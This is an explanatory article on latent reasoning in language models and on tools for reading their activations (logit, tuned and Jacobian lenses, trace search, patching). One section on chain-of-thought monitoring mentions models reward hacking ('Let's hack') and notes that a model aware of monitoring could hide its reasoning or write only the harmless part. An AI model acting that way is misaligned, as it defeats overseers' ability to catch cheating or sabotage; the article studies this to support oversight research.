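# Tools for analysing reasoning that happens in a model's activations

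## Written steps, hidden steps, and what a written step provides

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, a numeral or a punctuation mark. These models answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, or explicit reasoning. A person or a monitoring program can also read the steps to see where a solution went wrong. This isn't possible in latent reasoning, where the intermediate computation stays in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes while it runs, and never becomes text. Several groups have tried to make up for this with tools that analyse the activations directly, by projecting them onto words, overwriting them to see whether the answer changes, or training other models to describe them.

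Whether these tools can replace reading a model's written reasoning depends on what a written step provides. To understand that, we first need to know how the network uses the step.

### From vector to token

Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each input token with a vector, a list of perhaps 2,048 numbers in a small model. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position's vector separately. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the layers as refining the information in this stream step by step.

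After the last layer, the output layer scores the final vector against every entry in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) writes this as $\text{softmax}(Wh_t)$, where $h_t$ is the last hidden state (or activation) at position $t$ and $W$ holds the output layer's weights. The program that runs the model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

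A forward pass is one trip through the model's layers. Since the number of layers is fixed, a forward pass has room for only so many operations in a row. The model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back as input, which Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares to using a scratchpad. Attention lets a later position use what an earlier position computed, but it can't carry a result that first appears in layer 20 back to layer 5 at any later position. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that such a result can reach earlier layers only if the model writes it as a token, which then becomes input to the first layer.

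Take a team of 3 that recruits 5 new members, after which each current member recruits 2 more people. How many people are on the team? A model that reasons in text might write:

3 + 5 = 8
8 × 2 = 16
8 + 16 = 24

Once the 8 is in the text, the multiplication can start at layer 1 and use all of the model's layers. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes this effect when it summarises earlier theoretical work and says that written steps increase a network's "effective depth".

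Each step can also use attention to read the activations at earlier token positions, so a model can carry forward information that appears nowhere in its written steps. Information has to go through a token only to get from late layers back to early ones.

### Where steps can stay hidden

The simplest case is an ordinary model that answers 24 immediately. If it computed 8 and 16 along the way, it did so between its first and last layers. Ordinary models can do this with short problems. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered the unstated intermediate answer in two-step questions from the hidden states.

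A continuous-thought model has more room, because it feeds its own final vectors back in. Where a written step would stand, the model takes the last-layer vector and uses it as the next input, without choosing a word. Each such vector is a latent thought. In symbols,

$$h_t = F(\text{prompt},\, g(h_1), \dots, g(h_{t-1})), \qquad \text{next input} = g(h_t)$$

where $F$ is a forward pass and $g$ is whatever processing the vector undergoes before it goes back in. In Coconut, the model that Hao and colleagues introduced, $g$ does nothing and the vector goes back as it is. CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, proposed a few months later, passes the vector through a small two-layer network and a normalisation step. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, put the whole difference from explicit reasoning down to one missing operation, the decoding of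 the state into a token between steps.

With six latent thoughts, the team problem looks like this:

- In text: question → 3 + 5 = 8 → 8 × 2 = 16 → 8 + 16 = 24 → answer 24
- In latent thoughts: question → $h_1$ → $h_2$ → $h_3$ → $h_4$ → $h_5$ → $h_6$ → answer 24

If the second model works by the same steps as the first, an 8 and a 16 must be somewhere in those six vectors. But it might instead have calculated 8 × 3 = 24, because eight people who each bring in two more make a team three times as large. That calculation has no 16 in it. Both methods give 24, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

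A looped model hides computation in a different place, by running the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. For example, a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times applies its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which makes eight layer applications from four sets of weights. Zhu and colleagues find this division into an opening part, a loop and a closing part in several recent designs. Some fix the number of loops in advance, and others have a stopping rule that allows more passes for harder inputs. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more work before each token, so each written step can leave more out. The looped models open to outside inspection are mostly small, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses the technique, according to press reports recounted in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra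 model uses* (Kahn, 2026).

Counting the layer applications between one readable token and the next puts the two designs on the same scale. This count is close to what researchers call opaque serial depth. An ordinary four-layer model has 4 layer applications per token, and the looped one has 8. If the four-layer model produces six latent thoughts before it answers, it runs seven forward passes, or 28 layer applications, with no text in between.

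### How Coconut and CODI learn to skip the writing

A model trained only to predict words has not learned to use its own hidden state as an input. Both methods train it to do so, starting from problems with written solutions.

Coconut removes the written steps in stages. At stage $k$, Hao and colleagues replace the first $k$ steps of each solution with $k \times c$ latent thoughts, where $c$ is a number they choose. Special markers show where the latent thoughts begin and end. With $c = 1$, training on the team problem would go as follows.

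| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24, answer 24 |
| 1 | one latent thought, 8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24, answer 24 |
| 2 | two latent thoughts, 8 + 16 = 24, answer 24 |
| 3 | three latent thoughts, answer 24 |

Training uses the usual language-model loss, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the correct next token. The loss applies only to the text after the latent thoughts, so the thoughts themselves have no target. Training can still improve them because they are continuous vectors, and gradients can pass back through a vector but not through a discrete choice of word. The procedure is slow because $n$ latent thoughts need $n + 1$ sequential forward passes.

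For anyone who wants to interpret the result, the missing target is the important detail. Hao and colleagues stress that the objective does not push a latent thought to compress the step it replaced. It pushes the thought to help with whatever comes next. At stage 1 that probably means carrying an 8, because the next written step begins with one. At stage 3 only the answer is left, and any three vectors that lead to 24 do equally well. (Hao and colleagues also argue that a thought can hold several candidate next steps at once, a reading that later control experiments put in doubt.)

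CODI does without stages. Shen and colleagues train a single network on two tasks together. As teacher, it learns to produce the gold trace, meaning the known correct steps, followed by the answer. As student, it gets the question alone, produces six latent thoughts, and then has to give the answer. A third term ties the two together:

$$\text{total penalty} = w_1 T + w_2 S + w_3 D$$

Here $T$ and $S$ are the usual next-token penalties on the teacher's and the student's task, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are weights the researchers choose. $D$ is the average absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's activations at the colon in "The answer is:", taken over all the layers. This term adjusts only the student's side. The idea is that reading a worked solution shifts the activation at the colon in a particular way, and the student must produce the same shift through its latent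 thoughts. Researchers call this self-distillation, because the network learns from itself.

Shen and colleagues also leave the last step out of the training solutions. If a solution included "8 + 16 = 24", the teacher could copy the 24 into the answer, and its activation at the colon would carry little information about the reasoning. A CODI model's training solution for the team problem would therefore include 8 and 16 in the written steps, but 24 only as the answer.

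On GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, CODI built on GPT-2 Small answered 43.7% correctly. The same base model scored 44.1% with written steps and 19.1% when trained to answer directly. Coconut's published score was 34.1%. On the larger Llama 3.2 1B, CODI scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written steps and 30.9% for direct answers. The direct-answer models were trained without worked solutions, so we cannot attribute the gap between them and CODI to the latent thoughts alone.

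These are very small systems. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest model in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which compares both methods, is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that latent-reasoning methods typically use only around ten latent tokens, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe put the written reasoning of many current models at thousands of tokens per query. Coconut and CODI also learn from human-readable solutions, which may well make their vectors more word-like than those of a model that learned to reason without such solutions.

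### How much more a vector could hold

Latent reasoning is attractive partly because text is wasteful. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tokens in a chain of thought serve grammar and coherence, and that reducing the model's internal state to one word at every step loses detail.

Comparing the sizes of a token and a vector can easily overstate how much information is lost when a step is written down. In a model with roughly the dimensions of Llama 3.2 1B, one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. A vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers occupies 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits, about 1,900 times as much. Zhu and colleagues do the same calculation for a model with other dimensions, comparing 15 bits with 40,960, and get a ratio of about 2,700.

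But 32,768 bits is nominal storage, and most of it is not usable information. Changing the last binary digit of one number in the vector usually makes no difference to what the model does next. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) distinguishes the upper bound, which is the number of bits in the vector divided by the bits per token, from the number of tokens that a model can reliably reconstruct from the vector. Even then, the model reconstructed the 1,568 tokens of the title from an input vector that the researchers trained for the purpose, unlike a latent thought, which a model produces in one pass in the middle of a problem.

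The 17 bits per token are also a ceiling, and ordinary writing stays far below it. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) gives an example from the memory of AI agents. At 17 bits per token, a requirement of 110 to 281 bits fits into 7 to 17 tokens, but the most compact natural-language wording that the reading model could still decode took about 20 tokens for each component of the state. Readers, including human checkers, need redundancy.

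So the 1,900-fold gap is an upper limit on what a latent thought could conceal, not an estimate of what it does conceal. Either channel has more than enough room for the 8 in the team problem.

### What a checker gets from a written step

Suppose the model gets the team problem wrong by writing 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 18, then 8 + 18 = 26. Someone who sees only the answer can find out only that 26 is wrong. The written steps allow step-wise validation, which checks each intermediate step as well as the final answer. This is possible because text provides four things that a vector does not.

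Text has boundaries, so the checker can take the three lines here one at a time. In their developers' usual setup, Coconut and CODI produce six latent thoughts whether a problem needs one step or five, and their training doesn't force each thought to match one step. The calculation might be spread over two vectors, or finished by the third.

The content is readable in the sense that the checker and the model use the same symbol for eighteen. Chains of thought can vary a good deal in how readable they are and how much of the reasoning they contain. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls these properties legibility and coverage, and proposes tracking them by prompting any capable language model to grade the text.

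A written step also shows what it depends on. The 18 in the third line comes from the second, so the checker can see that the third line is correct arithmetic on a bad input and trace the error to the second line. A latent thought can depend on the prompt and every earlier thought, and finding out which of them it does depend on takes an experiment.

Finally, each written line is true or false, so a reader can check, for example, that 8 × 2 is not 18. A vector of 2,048 numbers has to be translated before anyone can check it this way, and if the translation is "18", the mistake may be in the model or in the translation. Process reward models, which score a solution one step at a time, depend on all four of these properties.

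### Unfaithful steps, and the argument for keeping them

The steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. It could work out 24 within one forward pass and write the three lines only because solutions in its training data look like that. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that written reasoning does not always match the process behind the answer, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this too. The latter mention a test, which is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model probably did not rely on the text.

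Korbak and colleagues, whose affiliations include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, nevertheless argue that written reasoning is worth preserving. They are concerned more with misconduct than with arithmetic. An automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning could flag a plan to cheat or sabotage before the model acts on it. Even an incomplete trace can be useful for this, and they give two reasons to expect that traces will be useful.

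One is necessity. For the architectural reason given above, a transformer has to pass any long enough chain of serial reasoning through its written tokens, so on sufficiently hard tasks some of the real reasoning must be in the text. If the most dangerous acts also require long planning, some of that planning should appear there too. The other is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. For example, models that exploited flaws in their training rewards have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, which allowed monitors to catch them.

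Propensity is the weaker support, since training could remove it or a model that recognises the monitoring could override it. Necessity is firmer, but it guarantees only that information is in the text. A human may not be able to understand that information, and a model might write only the harmless part of its reasoning. Some harmful acts also need little reasoning. Necessity does not apply to the team problem, which is short enough that a capable model could solve it in one pass.

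Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models do more of their reasoning in their activations, and there are already signs of this. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's researchers compared the company's models from GPT-5 onward and found that the newer ones increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026), which proposes a latent-reasoning method, acknowledges that text can support monitoring even when it is unfaithful, and that moving the reasoning into vectors may remove that support.

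A continuous-thought model doesn't need to write its reasoning steps down, because information can pass from its late layers back to its early ones without being turned into a word. Korbak and colleagues name such architectures among the main threats to monitoring, but they don't ask developers to rule them out. They think a developer who chooses a design without a readable chain of thought should weigh that loss against the gains and record the decision in the system card, the safety document that companies publish with a model.

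## Reading hidden states as words

The simplest way to read an intermediate hidden state as words is to apply the model's output layer to it and see which tokens score highest. Researchers call this the logit lens, after the logits, the raw scores the output layer gives each token. Some papers call it vocabulary projection.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Let $h_\ell$ be the activation that layer $\ell$ leaves in the residual stream. The logit lens computes

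$$\text{softmax}(W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

$W$ again holds the output layer's weights, and norm rescales the vector to the right size for the output layer. In the team problem, a hidden 8 should put the token "8" near the top of the list, but only if the model stores the 8 in roughly the form it would use to write it.

The logit lens needs no training, but $W$ was trained to decode only the last layer. Applying it to layer 5 assumes that the same direction means "8" in both layers. This assumption is reasonable for late layers, because each layer leaves most of the residual stream vector unchanged. In early layers it often fails, and the top tokens look like noise.

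The tuned lens first learns a correction for each layer:

$$\text{softmax}(W\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ to bring the readout at layer $\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This deals with the change of coordinates between layers, but it also trains the lens to predict how the computation will end. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that, on prompts that need an unstated intermediate result, the tuned lens tends to show the final output instead. In the team problem, it would tend to show 24 rather than the intermediate 16. They consider it less useful than the plain logit lens for looking at internal computation.

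Both lenses assume that the interesting content of a hidden state is a mixture of single tokens, after at most one linear correction. If no token names a concept, the concept can't appear in the list, and a number split into several tokens can appear only in fragments. Softmax also produces a ranking for any vector, so even a vector with no word-like content has ten top-ranked tokens.

Coconut and CODI avoid part of this problem because their latent thoughts come from the last layer, which $W$ was trained to decode. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the logit lens treats such a vector exactly as the model would if it were reasoning in text, so the top token is the one the model would have written there. But the model never writes that token, and its training only requires the vector to be useful as the next input.

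### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, also puts a matrix between the hidden state and the output layer. They get the matrix by measuring how a change to the hidden state affects the rest of the network, whereas the tuned lens gets its matrix by fitting predictions.

The measurement starts with the activation at some layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in a text. A tiny nudge to this vector passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector, both at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it:

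$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes with one number in the earlier vector.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things, namely what the activation generally disposes the model to say, and what the model happens to be doing with it in that prompt. To isolate the first, Gurnee and colleagues average over all starting positions, all later positions and a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text:

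$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This leaves one square matrix per layer, and the readout is

$$\text{softmax}(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. The two agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier layers, where the J-lens still produces readable content. In roughly the first third of the network, however, its readouts are mostly noise. Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens also picks up words that the model might output later rather than immediately.

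Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To continue it correctly, the model has to identify the animal as a spider and recall that spiders have eight legs, without writing "spider". The J-lens ranked "spider" highly in the middle layers. To test whether the model used "spider" to reach its answer, they measured how far the activation extended along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

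They repeated this with 50 two-step factual prompts. After the swap, the top answer was the one that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the "spider" direction doesn't simply have some "8" mixed into it, because then both swaps should work at the same depth.

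In an experiment closer to hidden calculation, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout moved through the layers from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to the rest of the word the model was copying. The written output contained no trace of the calculation. When Opus 4.5 had to answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 immediately, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in the order the calculation needs them. Activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another, confirmed that the model relied on these values at about the same depths.

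These experiments show that large transformers do some step-by-step work that a lens can follow, but all of it took place within single forward passes of Claude models. The models did not feed latent thoughts back in or loop through their layers, and adapting the method to models that do either would require some decisions. In a continuous-thought model, a small change to one latent thought also affects later forward passes, and ordinary pretraining text contains no latent thoughts to average over. In a looped model, the lens may need a different matrix for the same layer on each pass through the loop.

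Arithmetic may also be hard to read with the J-lens. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words across different questions, the swaps worked poorly for number words. They suggest that the model may handle small integers outside the part of its activations that the J-lens captures, or that its working representation of a number may not line up with the direction for the number's token. Most of the evidence on latent reasoning comes from arithmetic, so it would help to know which explanation is right.

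### Searching for whole solutions

A lens gives about ten tokens for each latent thought, and a person reading them can easily find the numbers they hope to find. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced manual inspection with an algorithm that checks whether an entire gold trace is present. They ran it on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B versions of both Coconut and CODI, using an enlarged version of GSM8k.

Their backtracking search works from the answer to the beginning:

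1. Apply the logit lens to each latent thought and keep the top 10 tokens.
2. Check that the correct answer is in the top 10 at the position where the model answers.
3. Look through the latent thoughts, from last to first, for the numbers that the final step of the gold trace combines.
4. Whenever one of these numbers turns up and is itself the result of an earlier step, look for that step's inputs at earlier positions.
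5. Count the trace as found if every number in it has a place.

For the team problem, the search would begin with 24 at the answer and then look for 8 and 16. If 16 appeared in the fifth thought, the search would have to find an 8 and a 2 before it, and a 3 and a 5 before the 8. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search once with the numbers in the question counted as already available, and once without. When those numbers are counted, the search has to find only 8 and 16 in the right order, because the question already contains 2, 3 and 5.

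When a model answered correctly, the search found at least one valid trace in 65 to 93% of cases with the allowance for question numbers. Coconut on GPT-2 scores highest, at 93%, and still reaches 65% without the allowance. The other three models score 65 to 71% with it but only 8 to 17% without it. Their latent thoughts mostly contain intermediate results but lack the numbers being combined.

Two published examples show the difference. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. Coconut on GPT-2 had 3 and 10 among the top three tokens of one thought and 30 at the top of the next. Later it had 5 and 8, followed by 40. In the other problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day for 30 days, and 4 yogurts cost $5. CODI on GPT-2 had 60 at the top of its first thought and 15 at the top of its third, and then answered 75. The reader has to infer the steps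 2 × 30 and 60 ÷ 4 from the question. The lens rarely shows operators in either model, so it usually can't distinguish 8 × 2 from 8 + 8.

With ten tokens at each of several positions, the search might match almost any trace. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by searching for five traces of the same length from other problems. Even the best of the five was found only 2 to 8% of the time, so the search does not match just anything. But the comparison slightly favours the method, because a trace from another problem gains little from the question's numbers, which the search does not have to find among the tokens. Wrong solutions built from those same numbers would have been a harder test.

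When the models answered wrongly, the search still found a gold trace in 24 to 36% of cases. In one example, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she started with. Coconut on GPT-2 had the correct intermediate value, 40, in one thought and the correct answer, 60, among its top ten tokens at the answer. But it ranked 140 first, apparently because it added the 40 instead of subtracting it. Checking only for the right steps would have missed this error, because they were all present.

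The search also misses some solutions that are there. One model combined two additions into one, which gave it a valid route that no list of gold traces contained. Another seems to have stored 30% as plain 30, where the gold trace had 30/100. In a third case the search wanted 21 and the lens showed 2100 and 210. For these reasons Dilgren and Wiegreffe regard their percentages as a lower bound. (They also built a second method, forward chaining, that doesn't need a gold trace.)

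The number of steps is a bigger problem. With numbers from the question allowed, the share of correct answers with a full trace fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI on GPT-2. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found something similar when they trained CODI on chains of polynomial calculations. They could decode every intermediate value in chains of two or three steps, but in longer chains, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary of the work, the middle values were missing.

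### Storing and computing in CODI

Finding the right numbers in the latent thoughts doesn't explain how the model divides the work among them. Goyal, Peters and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Scratchpad Thinking* that CODI's thoughts alternate, with even-numbered steps storing numbers and odd-numbered steps doing the arithmetic. They tested this with interventions as well as lenses. When they disturbed the features that represent numbers, accuracy fell most at the storing steps. When they made the model answer early, accuracy rose sharply after the computing steps.

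*neverix's shortform* describes an informal replication on the GPT-2 version of CODI. The top token was an intermediate result on odd-numbered thoughts and a seemingly random character on even-numbered ones. The even-numbered thoughts attended most to the thought just before them. neverix takes this as support for the alternation, in which the readable thoughts compute results and the unreadable ones store them.

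Another informal replication, which used both the logit lens and the tuned lens on a public CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B, also reports support for the alternation. But it reports the highest rate of readable answers at thoughts 2 and 4, and its interpretation is that the readable thoughts are the ones that store. The thought numbers may differ only because one replication counts from zero and the other from one, but that wouldn't settle which thoughts do the storing. Both replications found an alternation between readable and less readable thoughts, but their interpretations of it under the same theory are opposite.

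The tuned lens results are harder to interpret. On the team problem in the replication, the logit lens showed 8 and 16 but never the final answer. A tuned lens trained on ordinary text showed a 10 at thoughts 1, 3 and 5, which was counted as the final answer in the replication. But the correct answer is 24, and 10 is the sum of the three numbers in the question, so the tuned lens found the final answer only if the model itself answered 10.

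A tuned lens trained on CODI's own latent thoughts read those thoughts less well than the lens trained on text, and it failed to transfer to activations from outside the latent thoughts. A version trained only on the odd-numbered thoughts produced numbers nearly everywhere, even before the latent reasoning had begun. It had probably learned that a number usually comes next, which helps match the training target but doesn't reveal what a vector encodes. The success of the text-trained lens suggests that CODI's latent thoughts stay close to the activations the model has when it processes text.

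The alternation doesn't seem to be a general feature of latent reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar pattern in CODI on GPT-2, a less regular one in CODI on Llama, and none in Coconut. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) also reports a similar alternation in control models without latent training, so CODI's training method may not cause it.

### Lenses on a looped model

Huginn is a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening blocks, a loop of four blocks and two closing blocks, called the coda. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told Huginn to give only the answer and ran it with 16 loops, so each token passed through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks. They read each block's output with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which sends the activation through the two closing blocks before the output layer, as the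 model itself does after its last loop.

The two lenses decoded the same vectors differently. After the fourth block of the loop, the logit lens gave tokens such as "unity" and "friendships" for an arithmetic question, while the coda lens gave digits. After the first block, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". Anyone who tried only one lens at one block could have concluded that Huginn's hidden states were full of arithmetic, or that they were meaningless. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block is unusual because its output has to work as input to both the next loop and the coda.

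They then picked the most readable block for each lens and looked for signs of step-by-step reasoning. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn works through the sum in order, the 6 should rise in the rankings first and the 7 some loops later. On 67 questions that the model answered correctly, both tokens rose quickly in the first few loops, and the answer generally ranked above the intermediate result. Around the sixth loop the two swapped ranks in most examples, which might mean that the model was re-evaluating the answer. Lu and colleagues left that possibility for later work and concluded that there was little evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

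I̶t would be a mistake to read much into this about looped models in general.

The comparison token in these rankings was "the", which would be unlikely in any arithmetic answer, so an unrelated digit might have risen just as fast as the 6. Huginn is also bad at this kind of work, and got only 19% of the full set of questions right. On GSM8k without written steps, going from 4 loops to 32 raised its accuracy from 3.1% to 4.9%, and further loops added nothing. With written steps, it scored 24.9% under strict grading and 38.1% under lenient grading. A model that does this little reasoning in its loops has few hidden steps to find, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tools could have missed subtler or more distributed steps.

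Von Busch (2026) had more success with the coda lens in *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour BlueDot Impact project. When Huginn added 732 and 359, the lens showed the model's choice for the third token of the answer changing from 0 to 9 between loops 22 and 23. The model gave the correct answer, 1091, but with only 16 loops it would have written the wrong digit. The project offers a few worked examples, not a systematic test. They show an answer improving over the loops rather than a chain of intermediate results that someone could check one by one.

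### Word-like thoughts and unused ones

The best results in this area come from Coconut and CODI, which were trained on written solutions. This training may have made their vectors unusually word-like. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their encouraging results may be an artifact of it, and that the logit lens may not work on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

Huginn, which never learned to compress written solutions into its loops, comes closest to a test of this, and the lenses did worse on it. But it also differs from CODI in architecture, size and skill at arithmetic, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training data. Results also varied among the models trained on written solutions. For three of the four that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied, the top 10 tokens typically held at least 90% of the probability. CODI on Llama needed the top 5,000 to reach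 the same share, although its intermediate results still tended to rank first.

A readout can also show information that is present in an activation but that the model doesn't use. Bailey's 60 is an example. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their evidence correlational for this reason. Patching CODI's third and fifth latent thoughts is a more direct test of whether the model uses what they contain.

Gurnee and colleagues showed that a word can appear in the J-lens readout without the model's output depending on it. When a model was given a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model was naming a famous author who wrote in the passage's language or continuing the passage. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. A model can also use information that the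 readout doesn't show. When a model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, which requires some record of their length, but no number appeared in the readout.

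## Changing hidden states to see what they do

To find out whether a model uses the 8 that a lens shows in a latent thought, researchers change the vector, let the model finish its computation, and see what happens to the answer. They call this change an intervention.

### Ablation, patching and steering

In the common interventions, a researcher runs the model on a problem, replaces the hidden state at a chosen layer and position with a new vector, and lets the computation continue. The methods differ in where the new vector comes from.

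Ablation removes information from an activation. The simplest version replaces the activation with zeros. Another version replaces it with the average activation over many problems, which removes whatever is specific to the current problem and keeps what the problems have in common. Researchers can also add random noise, either to the original activation or to an average.

Patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. For example, a researcher might run the team problem once with 5 recruits and once with 4, and copy the third latent thought from the first run into the second. If that thought carries the 8 from 3 + 5, the second run should continue with 8 instead of 7.

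Steering keeps the original activation and adds a direction to it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is the direction of the change, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A researcher can get $v$ by subtracting the average activation in one group of cases from the average in another, or by calculating which small change would make a particular answer more likely.

In a continuous-thought model with six latent thoughts, changing the second also changes the third to sixth, unless the researcher holds those fixed. The sixth is the last, so changing it can affect only the answer.

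### A score for recovery

Patching experiments usually start with a clean run, in which the model gets the right answer, and a corrupted run, in which an altered input leads it to a different one. The researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how much of the clean output comes back. One way to score this is

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})}{D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}})}$$

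Each $P$ is the model's probability distribution over answers, and $D$ is a divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A score of 1 means the patch restored the clean output completely, and 0 means the output is as far from the clean one as it was before the patch.

In this example with invented numbers, the clean run is the team problem with 5 recruits, so the answer is 24. The corrupted run has 4 recruits, which gives 7, 14 and finally 21. The patch copies the third latent thought from the clean run into the corrupted run.

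| Run (invented probabilities) | 24 | 21 | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Corrupted, with the patch | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

$D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in which each answer contributes its clean probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. "Any other answer" contributes nothing because its probability is the same in every run.

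$$D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) = 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.46$$

$$D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}) = 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.12$$

Recovery is 1 − 0.12/1.46, or about 0.92.

Other studies score the same kind of experiment differently. Liang and Pan divide the accuracy the patch restores by the accuracy lost to the corruption. Applying that formula to the probability of 24 in the table gives (0.60 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 0.71. The same patch therefore scores 92% or 71% depending on the formula, so recovery figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same one.

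These scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patch that makes the model put most of its probability on some third answer gets a negative score. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) warns that when the corruption barely changes the output, the denominator is close to zero, so tiny effects become very large percentages.

### Necessity, sufficiency and backup routes

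Ablation tests whether a state is necessary by checking whether the model fails without it. Patching a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer when the rest of the run still favours the wrong one. A state can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the last sum in the team problem is 8 + 16, so a model that stores the two numbers in separate places needs both, and neither is sufficient alone.

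A hidden state can look unimportant if the model has a backup route to the same information. Suppose a model normally reads the 8 from its third thought but can also recompute 3 + 5 from the question. If a researcher ablates the third thought, the model recomputes the 8 and still answers 24. This result shows that the model can answer without the third thought, but not whether it used the thought before the ablation. To find the role of such a state, the researcher has to block several routes at once and then restore them one at a time.

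### The third and fifth thoughts in CODI

The team problem comes from *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), a short research sprint on CODI built on Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers wrote 20 templates for three-step problems, filled them with numbers from 1 to 10, and used 1,000 of the resulting prompts in most experiments.

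The logit lens showed the first intermediate value in the third latent thought and the second in the fifth. In the team problem, these values are 8 and 16. Both had high probability even on problems that the model got wrong. Accuracy rose sharply once the model had five rounds of latent reasoning, and a sixth round did not raise it further.

To test whether the model uses these values, Cywinski and colleagues chose ten combinations of starting numbers and put each into all 20 templates. They then overwrote one latent thought at a time with one of three vectors:

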